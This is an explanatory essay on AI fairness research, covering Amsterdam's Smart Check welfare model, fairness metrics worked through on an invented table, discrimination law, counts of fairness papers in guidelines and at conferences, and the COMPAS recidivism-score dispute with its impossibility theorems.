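# Fairness as the leading concern of AI ethics research, and the questions of process and problem framing it leaves out

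## How a prediction system is built and how its fairness is measured

AI ethics is the study of what the makers and users of artificial intelligence owe to the people it affects. Much of it is fairness research, which defines, measures or tries to reduce unequal treatment of social groups by AI systems. Fairness researchers mostly study prediction systems, which use records of past cases to estimate something unknown about a person, such as whether she will repay a loan, so that an institution can act on the estimate. Their main tools are fairness metrics, formulas that compare a system's outputs or errors across groups. Other scholars think the first questions should be who framed the problem, how the system changes the people it measures, who had a say in it, and whether anyone should have built it at all. This dispute is hard to follow without knowing how a prediction system is built and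 when someone measures its fairness.

Every city that pays welfare benefits has to choose which applications to look at more closely. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to help with that choice. The city gave its code and documents to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms across Europe. The newsroom's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the project from its first aims to its end.

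### From a goal to a decision

The people who run an institution usually set a project's initial goal, in words too imprecise for a computer to use. Amsterdam's officials wanted to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those they investigated. They also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than human caseworkers. Officials gave their reasons in *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch public list of government software: investigations bother people who are entitled to help, and wrongly paid benefits can leave residents in debt.

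The team then has to turn the goal into a target variable, a quantity that a model can predict. Often nobody has measured what matters, so the team uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants "good" sales staff and predicts sales figures instead. Police forces have used arrests as a proxy for crime. In Amsterdam the target variable was a yes-or-no label, "investigation-worthy", which stood in for whether an application was incorrect. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Managers, analysts and the people who manage the data usually decide on the target among themselves, more by negotiation than by rule.

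Amsterdam's developers took their data from past investigations, so the labels came from the caseworkers who had handled those files. More than half of the files were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. The developers gave the model 15 features (facts it could use as inputs) about each applicant, such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. They left out gender and ethnic background, though they knew that some of the remaining features might correlate closely with those traits.

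Data scientists are more fully responsible for training than for any other stage. A program adjusts the weight of each feature until the model's scores fit the labels on past cases as closely as possible, and the team then checks the model on cases it left out of training. Amsterdam chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature added to a score.

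To turn scores into decisions, the office sets a threshold and acts on any score above it. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56. A lower threshold catches more faulty applications but also sends more blameless people to an investigator. Managers usually help choose the threshold because this trade-off is a matter of policy and staff time, but it can also be treated as a technical setting. Lighthouse Reports concluded that Amsterdam's threshold was too low for live use, which is unsurprising given how many of the training files carried the label.

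Once the system is in use, frontline staff take over. According to the Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated it, and an employee of a different department decided on the benefit. Staff could also send an unflagged application for investigation. An investigator may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit the home, even if the benefit is eventually granted. Applicants seldom decide anything at the earlier stages, although in Amsterdam a citizen council on work and income advised on the design and use of the model, according to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024).

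### Protected groups and two kinds of discrimination

Researchers take most of the groups they compare from the law. A protected group is one defined by a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Amsterdam's list, which was partly its own, covered age, gender, nationality, Western or non-Western background, and parenthood.

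American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected trait, as a hiring model would if it deducted points for being a woman. Passi and Barocas point out that an employer could also do this less openly, by choosing a neutral-looking target variable because it tracks race, and that this would be hard to prove.

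Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one protected group more than others, even without a discriminatory motive. The US Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. According to FindLaw's summary, the company had introduced new job requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers and were unrelated to job performance. Once an employee has shown an unequal effect, the employer can still win but must justify the practice as job-related and necessary to the business, as the management primer *Diversity, disparate impact, and discrimination pursuant to Title VII* explains.

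The federal government no longer supports the disparate impact doctrine. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) traces this change to an executive order directing agencies to stop relying on the doctrine in enforcement. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines for employment unconstitutional. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), that opinion does not amend Title VII or eliminate private and state-law claims.

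European law has a similar pair of terms, direct and indirect discrimination. Both appear in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which deals with racial and ethnic origin and covers social security as well as employment. Its preamble excludes differences of treatment based on nationality (Official Journal of the European Communities, 2000). So when Amsterdam compared Dutch with non-Dutch applicants, it measured nationality, which is close to but not the same as the racial or ethnic origin that the directive protects.

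### Three metrics and one table

Suppose a city's model scores 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. To keep the arithmetic short, the model gives only two scores, 0.6 and 0.1, and the city flags everyone above 0.56. Someone later finds out whether each application contained an error. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.6 (flagged), error in the application | 12 | 24 |
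| Score 0.6 (flagged), no error | 8 | 16 |
| Score 0.1 (not flagged), error in the application | 8 | 6 |
| Score 0.1 (not flagged), no error | 72 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome being predicted. It is 20 percent in group A (12 + 8) and 30 percent in group B (24 + 6).

In the formulas below, S is the group, R is the score, and Ŷ is the system's decision, where Ŷ = 1 means a flag. Y is the truth, where Y = 1 means the application contains an error. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true. Carey and Wu's *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) sorts most such metrics into three families, and each metric here comes from a different one.

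**Demographic parity** holds when the system flags the same share of every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = B)

The city flags 20 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, so demographic parity fails. Some researchers don't require the rates to be equal. They compare the share of each group that gets the good outcome, which here means not being flagged, and require the lower share to be at least 0.8 times the higher. This threshold matches the "four-fifths rule" from disparate impact law. In the table, the shares are 80 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B. The ratio is 0.75, so the system fails this test too.

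**Equalized odds** takes the truth into account. It holds when people whose applications contain errors face the same chance of a flag in every group, and people whose applications are in order do too:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = B)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = B)

The top line compares true positive rates. The model catches 12 of the 20 faulty applications in group A, or 60 percent, and 24 of the 30 in group B, or 80 percent. The line below it compares false positive rates, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. That is 8 of 80 in group A, or 10 percent, and 16 of 70 in group B, or about 23 percent. Both rates differ between the groups, so the model fails both tests. Among applicants who have made no mistake, those in group B are more than twice as likely to face an investigator as those in group A.

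**Calibration** turns the question round. It starts from the score and holds when a given score means the same probability in every group:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = A) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, S = B), for every score r

Among people with a score of 0.6, 12 of 20 in group A and 24 of 40 in group B have an error, which is 60 percent in each group. Among people with a score of 0.1, 8 of 80 in group A and 6 of 60 in group B have one, which is 10 percent in each group. The scores are exactly calibrated, so a caseworker can read a score the same way whichever group the applicant belongs to.

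The same predictions fail two metrics and pass another. Several researchers have proved that an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration when base rates differ, so this conflict is not specific to the invented numbers.

Amsterdam's first model showed much the same pattern. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 percent of Dutch applicants. Among people who did not merit investigation, it flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch and 26 percent of the Dutch. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 40 percent of the time compared with 33 percent for non-Dutch applicants, so the model was harder on the Dutch if judged only by how reliable its flags were.

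The city settled on another measure, the share of everyone in a group who is wrongly flagged. In the invented table that is 8 percent for group A and 16 percent for group B; in Amsterdam it was 13.7 percent for Dutch applicants and 17.7 percent for the rest. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that should fall evenly. The measure is also more practical, because staff need to check only the people the model flags, while a false positive rate also requires knowing the truth about people whom nobody had a reason to investigate.

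### Where in the process each metric applies

Calibration is a property of scores, so a team can test it as soon as training ends, before anyone has picked a threshold. Demographic parity and equalized odds concern flags, so they are undefined until a threshold exists. If the city in the example lowers its threshold to 0.05, it flags all 200 people. The scores don't change, so calibration doesn't either, but every rate in the formulas for demographic parity and equalized odds becomes 100 percent. Both metrics then hold perfectly, even though the city carries out 150 needless investigations.

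The metrics also differ in how much they depend on the target variable, Y. Demographic parity does not use Y, so a team can compute it without knowing which applications contained errors. Equalized odds and calibration do use Y, which in practice is whatever label the institution has recorded. Suppose that caseworkers judged group B more harshly, and that 8 of its 24 "correct" flags were on people who had made no error. The true share of errors among flagged people in group B would then be 16 of 40, or 40 percent, and the true false positive rate would be 24 of 78, or about 31 percent. The city's table would still show 60 percent and 23 percent. Passi and Barocas make the general point that if the same process labelled both the training cases and the test cases, the test measures how well the model predicts the label and does not reveal mistakes in the label.

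A team's response to a bad result also builds on earlier choices. Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality, so the city's developers reweighted the training files and retrained the model. Among past files labelled "investigation-worthy", they gave more weight to those of Western applicants and less to those of non-Western applicants, and they did the reverse among the other files. They left the labels as the caseworkers had written them. On the city's chosen measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost closed.

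The city then piloted the new model on live applications in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but they found faulty applications at a barely higher rate than the old procedure. The pilot failed on both the city's original goal and its fairness measure, and in late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

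The formulas leave out the last stage, the consequences. A wrongly flagged applicant counts as one false positive whether the investigator briefly checks a bank statement and closes the file or goes to the applicant's home.

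## How much of AI ethics research is about fairness

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) cites several scholars at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, who think their community spends too much effort on a few narrow topics, such as mathematical definitions of fair outcomes, and too little on how to govern AI. Whether they are right about the wider field depends on what one counts. Fairness is clearly the leading topic in papers from FAccT's first four years. It is one of several leading topics in published statements of AI principles, and it trails safety at the big machine learning conferences.

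### Statements of principles

Governments, companies and charities have written hundreds of documents on how AI should be built and used. Reviewers usually compare a set of these documents by noting the principles in each, grouping similar principles into themes, and counting how many documents contain each theme.

Fairness was the most common theme in a 2020 review of 36 documents by Fjeld, Achten and colleagues. They grouped 47 principles into eight themes, according to *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025). *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), reports that fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents, safety and security in 81 percent, and human control of technology in 69 percent. But privacy and accountability each appeared in 97 percent, or all but one document, and transparency in 94 percent, or all but two.

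Other reviewers ranked the principles differently. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found transparency in 73 of 84 documents and "justice and fairness" in 68, and no principle appeared in all 84. In Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a smaller review, fairness tied with privacy and accountability at 77 percent. Franzke's 2022 review of 70 guidelines ranked transparency, privacy and accountability highest. These reviews are not independent, since more than half of Fjeld's documents were also in Jobin's set. Some of the disagreement must come from how the reviewers sorted principles into themes.

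Corrêa and colleagues reviewed a larger set of 200 documents from 37 countries by hand. Fairness was again among the five most common principles, and reliability and safety appeared in 78 percent of the documents. Fairness was the most common principle among advocacy groups and other non-governmental organizations (88 percent), transparency among governments (90 percent), and reliability among companies (88 percent). Fairness was the top principle in 2014, accountability in 2017, and transparency in 2018. The 2014 result probably rests on few documents, because almost two thirds of the set dates from 2017 to 2019.

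A mention of fairness in these documents can mean many things. Jobin and colleagues put diversity, accessibility, remedy, redress and the ability to challenge a decision in the same category as non-discrimination, so a guideline that asked only for a right of appeal, which is a matter of process, would have counted toward fairness. Corrêa and colleagues found one document that defines fairness as economic opportunity for all and another that defines it as not harming people unjustly. Most documents mentioned discrimination without defining it.

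The choice of search words matters just as much in computer-based counts. In *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) analyzed the text of 436 English-language charters that had appeared in earlier reviews or inventories. They found "fair" or "fairness" in 72 percent of the charters, but a theme made up of "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias" in 48 percent. Using the keywords that Jobin and colleagues had listed for justice and fairness, they found 78 documents, or 18 percent, compared with 257 for transparency. They concluded that fairness had become a common term in every area of AI ethics, perhaps with several meanings, but they saw little substantial discussion of social justice.

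Guidelines are weak evidence of what researchers work on, and finding that out requires counting their papers. Academic institutions wrote only an eighth of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, and the team deliberately excluded academic papers.

### Papers at FAccT

Laufer and colleagues labelled 224 papers by topic, including some extended abstracts, from the 2018 to 2021 proceedings of FAccT, the best-known conference in the field. They began with the three topics in the conference's name (fairness, accountability and transparency), tested their scheme on a fifth of the papers, and then added a fourth topic, long-term impact. A paper could have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

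Fairness was a topic in 69 percent of the papers. Transparency and accountability each appeared in 26 percent and long-term impact in 17 percent, while 31 percent dealt with something else, such as privacy.

A conference with "fairness" in its name will attract papers about fairness, so the 69 percent is weak evidence about AI ethics research elsewhere. The gap between topics is more informative, because accountability and transparency are also in the name, yet fairness drew more than two and a half times as many papers as either.

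The team also found that most of the fairness papers were about unequal outcomes between social groups, which metrics such as demographic parity and equalized odds measure. Few were about procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is reached. Most of the accountability papers proposed technical audits or industry standards, and very few examined regulation or how to enforce it.

Labelling papers this way involves judgment. All five researchers described themselves as liberal, progressive or left-wing, and said they began the study convinced that FAccT needed a wider range of issues and politics. If they expected to find a narrow field, they may have labelled papers accordingly. Their computer analyses are a partial check, because these grouped the papers without using the labels.

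One of these was a topic model, a program that finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same papers. The researchers asked for 22 topics and discarded one made up of filler words such as "may" and "should". Four of the remaining 21 were about fairness, including one built around words like "parity", "protected" and "sensitive". The fairness topics, together with machine learning, dominated the proceedings every year.

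As another check, the team mapped citations among FAccT papers and the outside papers that cite them or are cited by them. Of the ten largest clusters in this network, four were about fairness in machine learning, bias in language or vision systems, or racial disparities. Others were about explaining models, privacy, and a broad mix of social science, ethics and accountability. Fairness looks less dominant here than in the hand labelling, which fits the idea that FAccT papers lean toward fairness more than the surrounding literature does.

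Attention to accountability at FAccT also grew every year from 2018 to 2021, and papers on law, social science and ethics became more common. The team asked people involved in the conference which further values it should address, and their answers included participation, agency, and freedom from oppression. But only 60 of the 918 people they emailed took part, so these answers may come mainly from those who were already dissatisfied.

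### Papers at six conferences

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, covers a much larger body of work. It counts papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. Two of them, FAccT and AIES, specialize in the ethics and social effects of AI. The other four (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) are general AI and machine learning conferences. Only about 8 percent of their accepted papers are on responsible AI, but they are so large that they still account for much of the total. In 2021 the six conferences accepted 644 responsible AI papers, almost three times as many as Laufer and colleagues found in four years of FAccT.

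The count covers four subtopics, of which these are the three largest in 2025:

| Year | Security and safety | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 215 | 150 | 189 |
| 2022 | 285 | 169 | 231 |
| 2023 | 276 | 212 | 393 |
| 2024 | 521 | 408 | 355 |
| 2025 | 641 | 462 | 405 |

Safety had more papers than fairness in all five years. Fairness also had fewer papers than transparency until 2024, and in 2023 it ranked last of the four topics, one paper behind privacy and data governance. It has since risen to second.

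Stanford HAI found these papers by searching for keywords related to responsible AI. A keyword search is easy to repeat every year and treats all conferences alike, but it depends on the words authors use. It found only 67 percent of FAccT's papers in 2025 and 55 percent of those at AIES. Nearly all papers at those two conferences concern responsible AI in the ordinary sense, so the search probably missed many of them. Papers about who takes part in design, or whether a system should exist, seem especially likely to have been missed, because neither question belongs to any of the four subtopics.

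The subtopics also overlap. A paper on whether a privacy technique makes a model less accurate for minority groups could count under both privacy and fairness. In 2025 the four subtopic counts add up to 1,756, but there were only 1,521 papers, so at least 235 entries are repeats. The 462 fairness papers and the 641 safety papers may therefore include some of the same papers, and the figures are not shares of a whole.

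Safety's lead depends partly on how topics are grouped. Stanford HAI's safety category combines protection against hackers and misuse with the prevention of harm more generally, though the report defines them separately elsewhere. If they had been counted separately, fairness would have been the largest subtopic in 2025 unless one of the two made up more than about 72 percent of the combined category. Other researchers group the topics differently. Corrêa and colleagues included work on fairness, privacy and interpretability when they wrote that about 2 percent of papers at NeurIPS 2021 were related to safety.

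Still, fairness would be the dominant topic at these conferences only if the boundaries were drawn very differently. Even if all 462 papers were mainly about fairness, they would make up only 30 percent of the responsible AI papers in 2025.

### The make-up of fairness research

Fairness research has kept growing even where it isn't the leading topic. The AI Index count of fairness papers roughly tripled between 2021 and 2025, as did the count for safety. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rise in a separate collection of 692 papers on AI bias, from 53 published in 2021 to 156 in 2025. Most of that growth came by 2023, when the yearly count reached 145, whereas the AI Index count more than doubled after 2023.

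Shrestha and colleagues searched five large databases and the FAccT proceedings with combinations of terms such as "bias", "artificial intelligence" and "decision-making". They then followed citations to find more papers and checked by hand that each was relevant. Because they set out to collect only research on bias, their results show what fairness researchers study and where they work, but not how much of AI ethics research is about fairness.

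The team assigned each paper to one of five areas according to its main focus:

- general fairness and bias mitigation: 319 papers (46 percent)
- language models and language processing: 151 (22 percent)
- health: 115 (17 percent)
- recommender systems, which suggest products or media: 69 (10 percent)
- methods for data about networks and relationships: 38 (5 percent)

The general papers offer definitions, tests and corrections meant to work in any setting, whether the model scores applicants for welfare or for loans. They are also the most cited, with a median of 13 citations, compared with 9 for the whole collection. Much fairness research therefore starts from a prediction task that somebody else has already defined. This is a reasonable way to develop a general tool, but it leaves the choice of task to the tool's users.

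The first author, who usually leads the work, was in the United States for 48.7 percent of all the papers and 58.3 percent of the general ones. The first author was in China for 1.3 percent of the general papers. In the wider field, China contributed more than the United States in 2025, with 812 responsible AI papers at the six conferences in the AI Index compared with 394. Shrestha and colleagues worry that assumptions from a few countries end up in methods that others treat as universal, though they acknowledge that their data don't show the methods working worse elsewhere. Their databases also favor English-language journals and conferences, which probably exaggerates the American share, but they doubt that wider coverage would reverse the pattern.

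Fairness and safety led in different parts of the field at the same time. FAccT's papers were mostly about fairness through 2021, and in that year safety was already ahead at the six conferences, so the counts don't show that safety overtook fairness across AI ethics. The complaint about fairness's share of the research is best supported in the narrower form that FAccT's own critics gave it, which is that through 2021 researchers at the main AI ethics conference wrote mostly about fairness, and in doing so mostly compared outcomes between groups and seldom asked how the decisions were made.

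## Why fairness became the most visible account of ethical AI

There are four common explanations for the prominence of fairness. Discrimination law already contained concepts that researchers could borrow. A public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, gave the subject a memorable case. Fairness suits the methods of computer scientists, and technology companies may prefer it to harder questions about their products. The evidence is strongest for the COMPAS dispute and the fit with computer science. Discrimination law explains where the ideas came from better than why they spread so widely, and company interests explain little about how the subject began.

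### Concepts from discrimination law

Congress wrote Title VII with human managers in mind. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) asked how the law would apply to employers who rely on data mining, the use of software to find patterns in past records. In a summary for the federal agency that enforces Title VII, they said the article explained why data-driven decisions can discriminate unintentionally and how the law would treat such cases.

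An employer cannot prevent this by deleting race from the records, because other facts may reveal it. Barocas (2019) calls this problem "redundant encodings" in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*. Accurate predictions often depend on facts that correlate with a protected trait. Barocas sees no obvious way to decide how strong the correlation must be before it is worrying, or how relevant a fact must be to justify using it anyway. Disparate impact doctrine at least gives courts a way to handle this dilemma by requiring the employer to justify the unequal effect.

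Researchers could also borrow a list of groups to compare and a rough threshold from the law. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard test as choosing a metric, computing it on test data and comparing the result with a fixed threshold such as the four-fifths rule.

The law also gives people a way to challenge unfairness. A rejected applicant can sue over a selection rule that harms a protected group, but she has no comparable claim that the employer chose the wrong thing to predict, unless that choice also harmed such a group.

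This legal work began before the COMPAS dispute. Grimmelmann (2014), in *Discrimination by Database*, reviewed a draft of Barocas and Selbst's article eighteen months before the COMPAS story appeared, and thought algorithms made an old problem "new and urgent". Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the statistical work back further, to formal definitions of a fair test from the 1960s, when psychologists were working out what the Civil Rights Act of 1964 meant for hiring tests. Some of those definitions match ones machine learning researchers use now.

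The concepts were available for years before fairness became a leading topic in AI, so something else must explain the timing. Researchers could not take an agreed goal from discrimination law either. Barocas and Selbst describe a tension between the anticlassification theory, that the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by protected traits, and the antisubordination theory, that it should undo the disadvantages of groups that society has kept down. Amsterdam's developers used nationality to reweight their training files, which is easy to defend on the antisubordination theory but hard on the anticlassification theory.

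The case that made AI fairness famous also came from the criminal courts, where Title VII does not apply. A defendant who alleges unconstitutional racial discrimination there generally has to prove intent, not just an unequal effect. The idea of disparate impact had thus spread well beyond the people who could sue over it.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed the software. COMPAS uses a questionnaire and criminal records to score each defendant from 1 to 10, and labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

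In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a story about these scores that contrasted two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, got a high score. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had shoplifted tools and had already served time for armed robbery, got a low one. Two years later Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

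To find out whether such mistakes followed a pattern, reporters obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The team kept only the people scored before trial and matched them to later criminal records by name and date of birth. It counted someone as having reoffended if police arrested and jailed them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

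| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders rated medium or high (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Share of reoffenders rated low (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Share of those rated medium or high who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

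Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high COMPAS score. White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have received a low score. When ProPublica compared defendants with similar criminal histories, ages and later conduct, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

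Northpointe reanalyzed the same data and "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. Its defense relied on the last row of the table, which shows that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Statisticians call this predictive parity. Anthony Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, showed that the scores were calibrated too, so a score of 7, for example, meant about the same chance of reoffending in either group.

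Some critics also thought ProPublica had set its threshold too low by counting medium scores as predictions of crime. But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that a large gap in error rates remained at a much higher threshold.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later reported a more serious flaw. ProPublica meant to include only people it could follow for two years, but it misapplied this rule to those who had reoffended and kept too many of them. As a result, the two-year reoffending rate in the dataset is 45.1 percent instead of 36.2 percent. The error also distorts the measured reliability of the scores, which was the measure Northpointe favored. It has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

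There is good evidence that publicity mattered, because a similar finding had attracted far less notice ten years earlier. In 2006 Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army studied a different risk tool on 532 men in a work-release program. The tool had wrongly classified 42.7 percent of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of the white men. ProPublica took its method of comparing errors from this study. In 2014 US Attorney General Eric Holder asked the US Sentencing Commission to study bias in risk scores, but when ProPublica published its analysis, the commission said it was not doing so. ProPublica had a national audience, defendants whose names and faces readers could remember, and a dataset that anyone could download.

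COMPAS also faced a complaint about process at the time. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, argued that using it at his sentencing violated his right to due process, partly because the company kept its formula secret and he could not challenge it. In July 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to keep considering the scores as long as they also received warnings about the tool's limitations. Within four months of ProPublica's story, computer scientists had stated the question about error rates mathematically and proved a theorem about it.

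### Why both sides' figures could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed about the numbers. They disagreed about which numbers should be equal, and Chouldechova proved that COMPAS could not have satisfied both of them. The proof uses four quantities, each measured within one group:

- **p** is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
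- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

Take a group of N people. Of these, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) · pN of them. A share PPV of all flags are correct, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags:

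(1 − FNR) · pN · (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. N cancels out, which leaves:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − PPV)/PPV] · (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 70 percent of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30 percent of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.3). In the first group, the base rate of reoffending is 50 percent. The tool correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 150 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 30 percent. In the second group, the base rate is 30 percent. The tool correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 90 of the other 700 people, a false positive rate of about 13 percent.

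Equal false positive rates would require giving up something else. The developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 30 percent while still catching 70 percent of its reoffenders. The tool would then flag 210 people in that group wrongly and 210 correctly, so only half of its flags there would be right. Or the developer could lower the first group's rate to 13 percent and keep its flags 70 percent reliable, but the tool would then miss 70 percent of that group's reoffenders.

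If white defendants had reoffended as often as Black defendants, with PPV and FNR unchanged, the same equation would put their false positive rate at about 38 percent instead of 23. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for roughly 15 points of the 21-point gap in COMPAS false positive rates. Most of the rest arises because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

But this calculation treats arrests as an accurate measure of offending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the measured base rates differ more than the true ones. Canadian researchers writing about a similar tool in 2013 said that bias in the justice system might distort measures of reoffending.

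Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group who receive a given score, the share who reoffend matches the probability that the score states.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
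- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. It can come close to meeting them only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The theorem also covers scores people assign by judgment, so replacing the software with a human assessor would not remove the conflict.

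The proofs do not settle who was right about COMPAS. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. But Chouldechova showed why someone might care more about error rates when a high score brings a harsher penalty. Suppose courts gave twelve months to everyone with a medium or high score and no time to anyone else. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, ProPublica's error rates imply that Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. If a high score instead brought extra help, as it does in some programs, the same gap in error rates would not mean harsher punishment.

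The dispute had become an unusually good research problem. It mattered to the public, it had a precise mathematical form, and no improvement to the software short of perfect prediction would resolve it. Researchers could go on to ask which metric suits which decision, or how much a fairness constraint reduces accuracy.

Researchers still use the COMPAS case ten years later. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that the COMPAS dataset contains racial bias and that common AI models make it worse, and argues that some corrections reduce accuracy less than critics assume. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) teaches COMPAS as an example and compares ProPublica's figure of 61 percent for the tool's accuracy with Northpointe's 68 percent, but these are different measures. The 61 percent is the share of flagged people who reoffended, while the 68 percent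 is the chance that the tool correctly ranks two defendants by risk. ProPublica's figure for the second measure was 63.6 percent.

### A question that researchers can compute

In a 2019 review of ethics guidelines, Hagendorff found fairness mentioned as often as privacy and accountability, and argued that the favored principles are those engineers can treat as technical problems. An engineer can protect privacy by adding random noise to data, make a model more explainable by simplifying it, and reduce unfairness by adjusting the model until a metric improves. Engineers have no similar procedure for raising the low pay of people who label training data, or for deciding whether a welfare office should score applicants at all.

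Software engineers have developed this approach extensively. The survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) defines a "fairness bug" as an imperfection in software that makes its results depart from the fairness conditions its developers wanted. Testers can look for such bugs by running the code, as they would for any other fault, but they need a fairness condition to test against. The survey notes that different definitions of fairness can require different tests.

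Fairness metrics are also easy for outsiders to apply, because they don't require a tool's formula. ProPublica needed only scores, outcomes and each person's race, which it could get because Florida has strong public-records laws. Outsiders have had more trouble describing how COMPAS works. In 2018 a study in *Science Advances* described the tool as using 137 inputs. The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score.

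Ready-made datasets make the work easier still. Laufer and colleagues found that 75 of the 224 FAccT papers they examined used an existing dataset, and three datasets came up most often:

| Dataset | What a model predicts from it | Papers, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Whether a person in the 1994 US census earned over $50,000 a year | 14 (18.7%) |
| COMPAS | Whether a Broward County defendant would reoffend | 13 (17.3%) |
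| German Credit | Whether a loan applicant was a good or bad credit risk | 8 (10.7%) |

Anyone can download these files, train a model and report a metric without dealing with a court, a bank or the people affected. Sharing a dataset is scientifically useful because it lets researchers compare methods on the same cases, but they also inherit the same target variable and mistakes, including the extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file.

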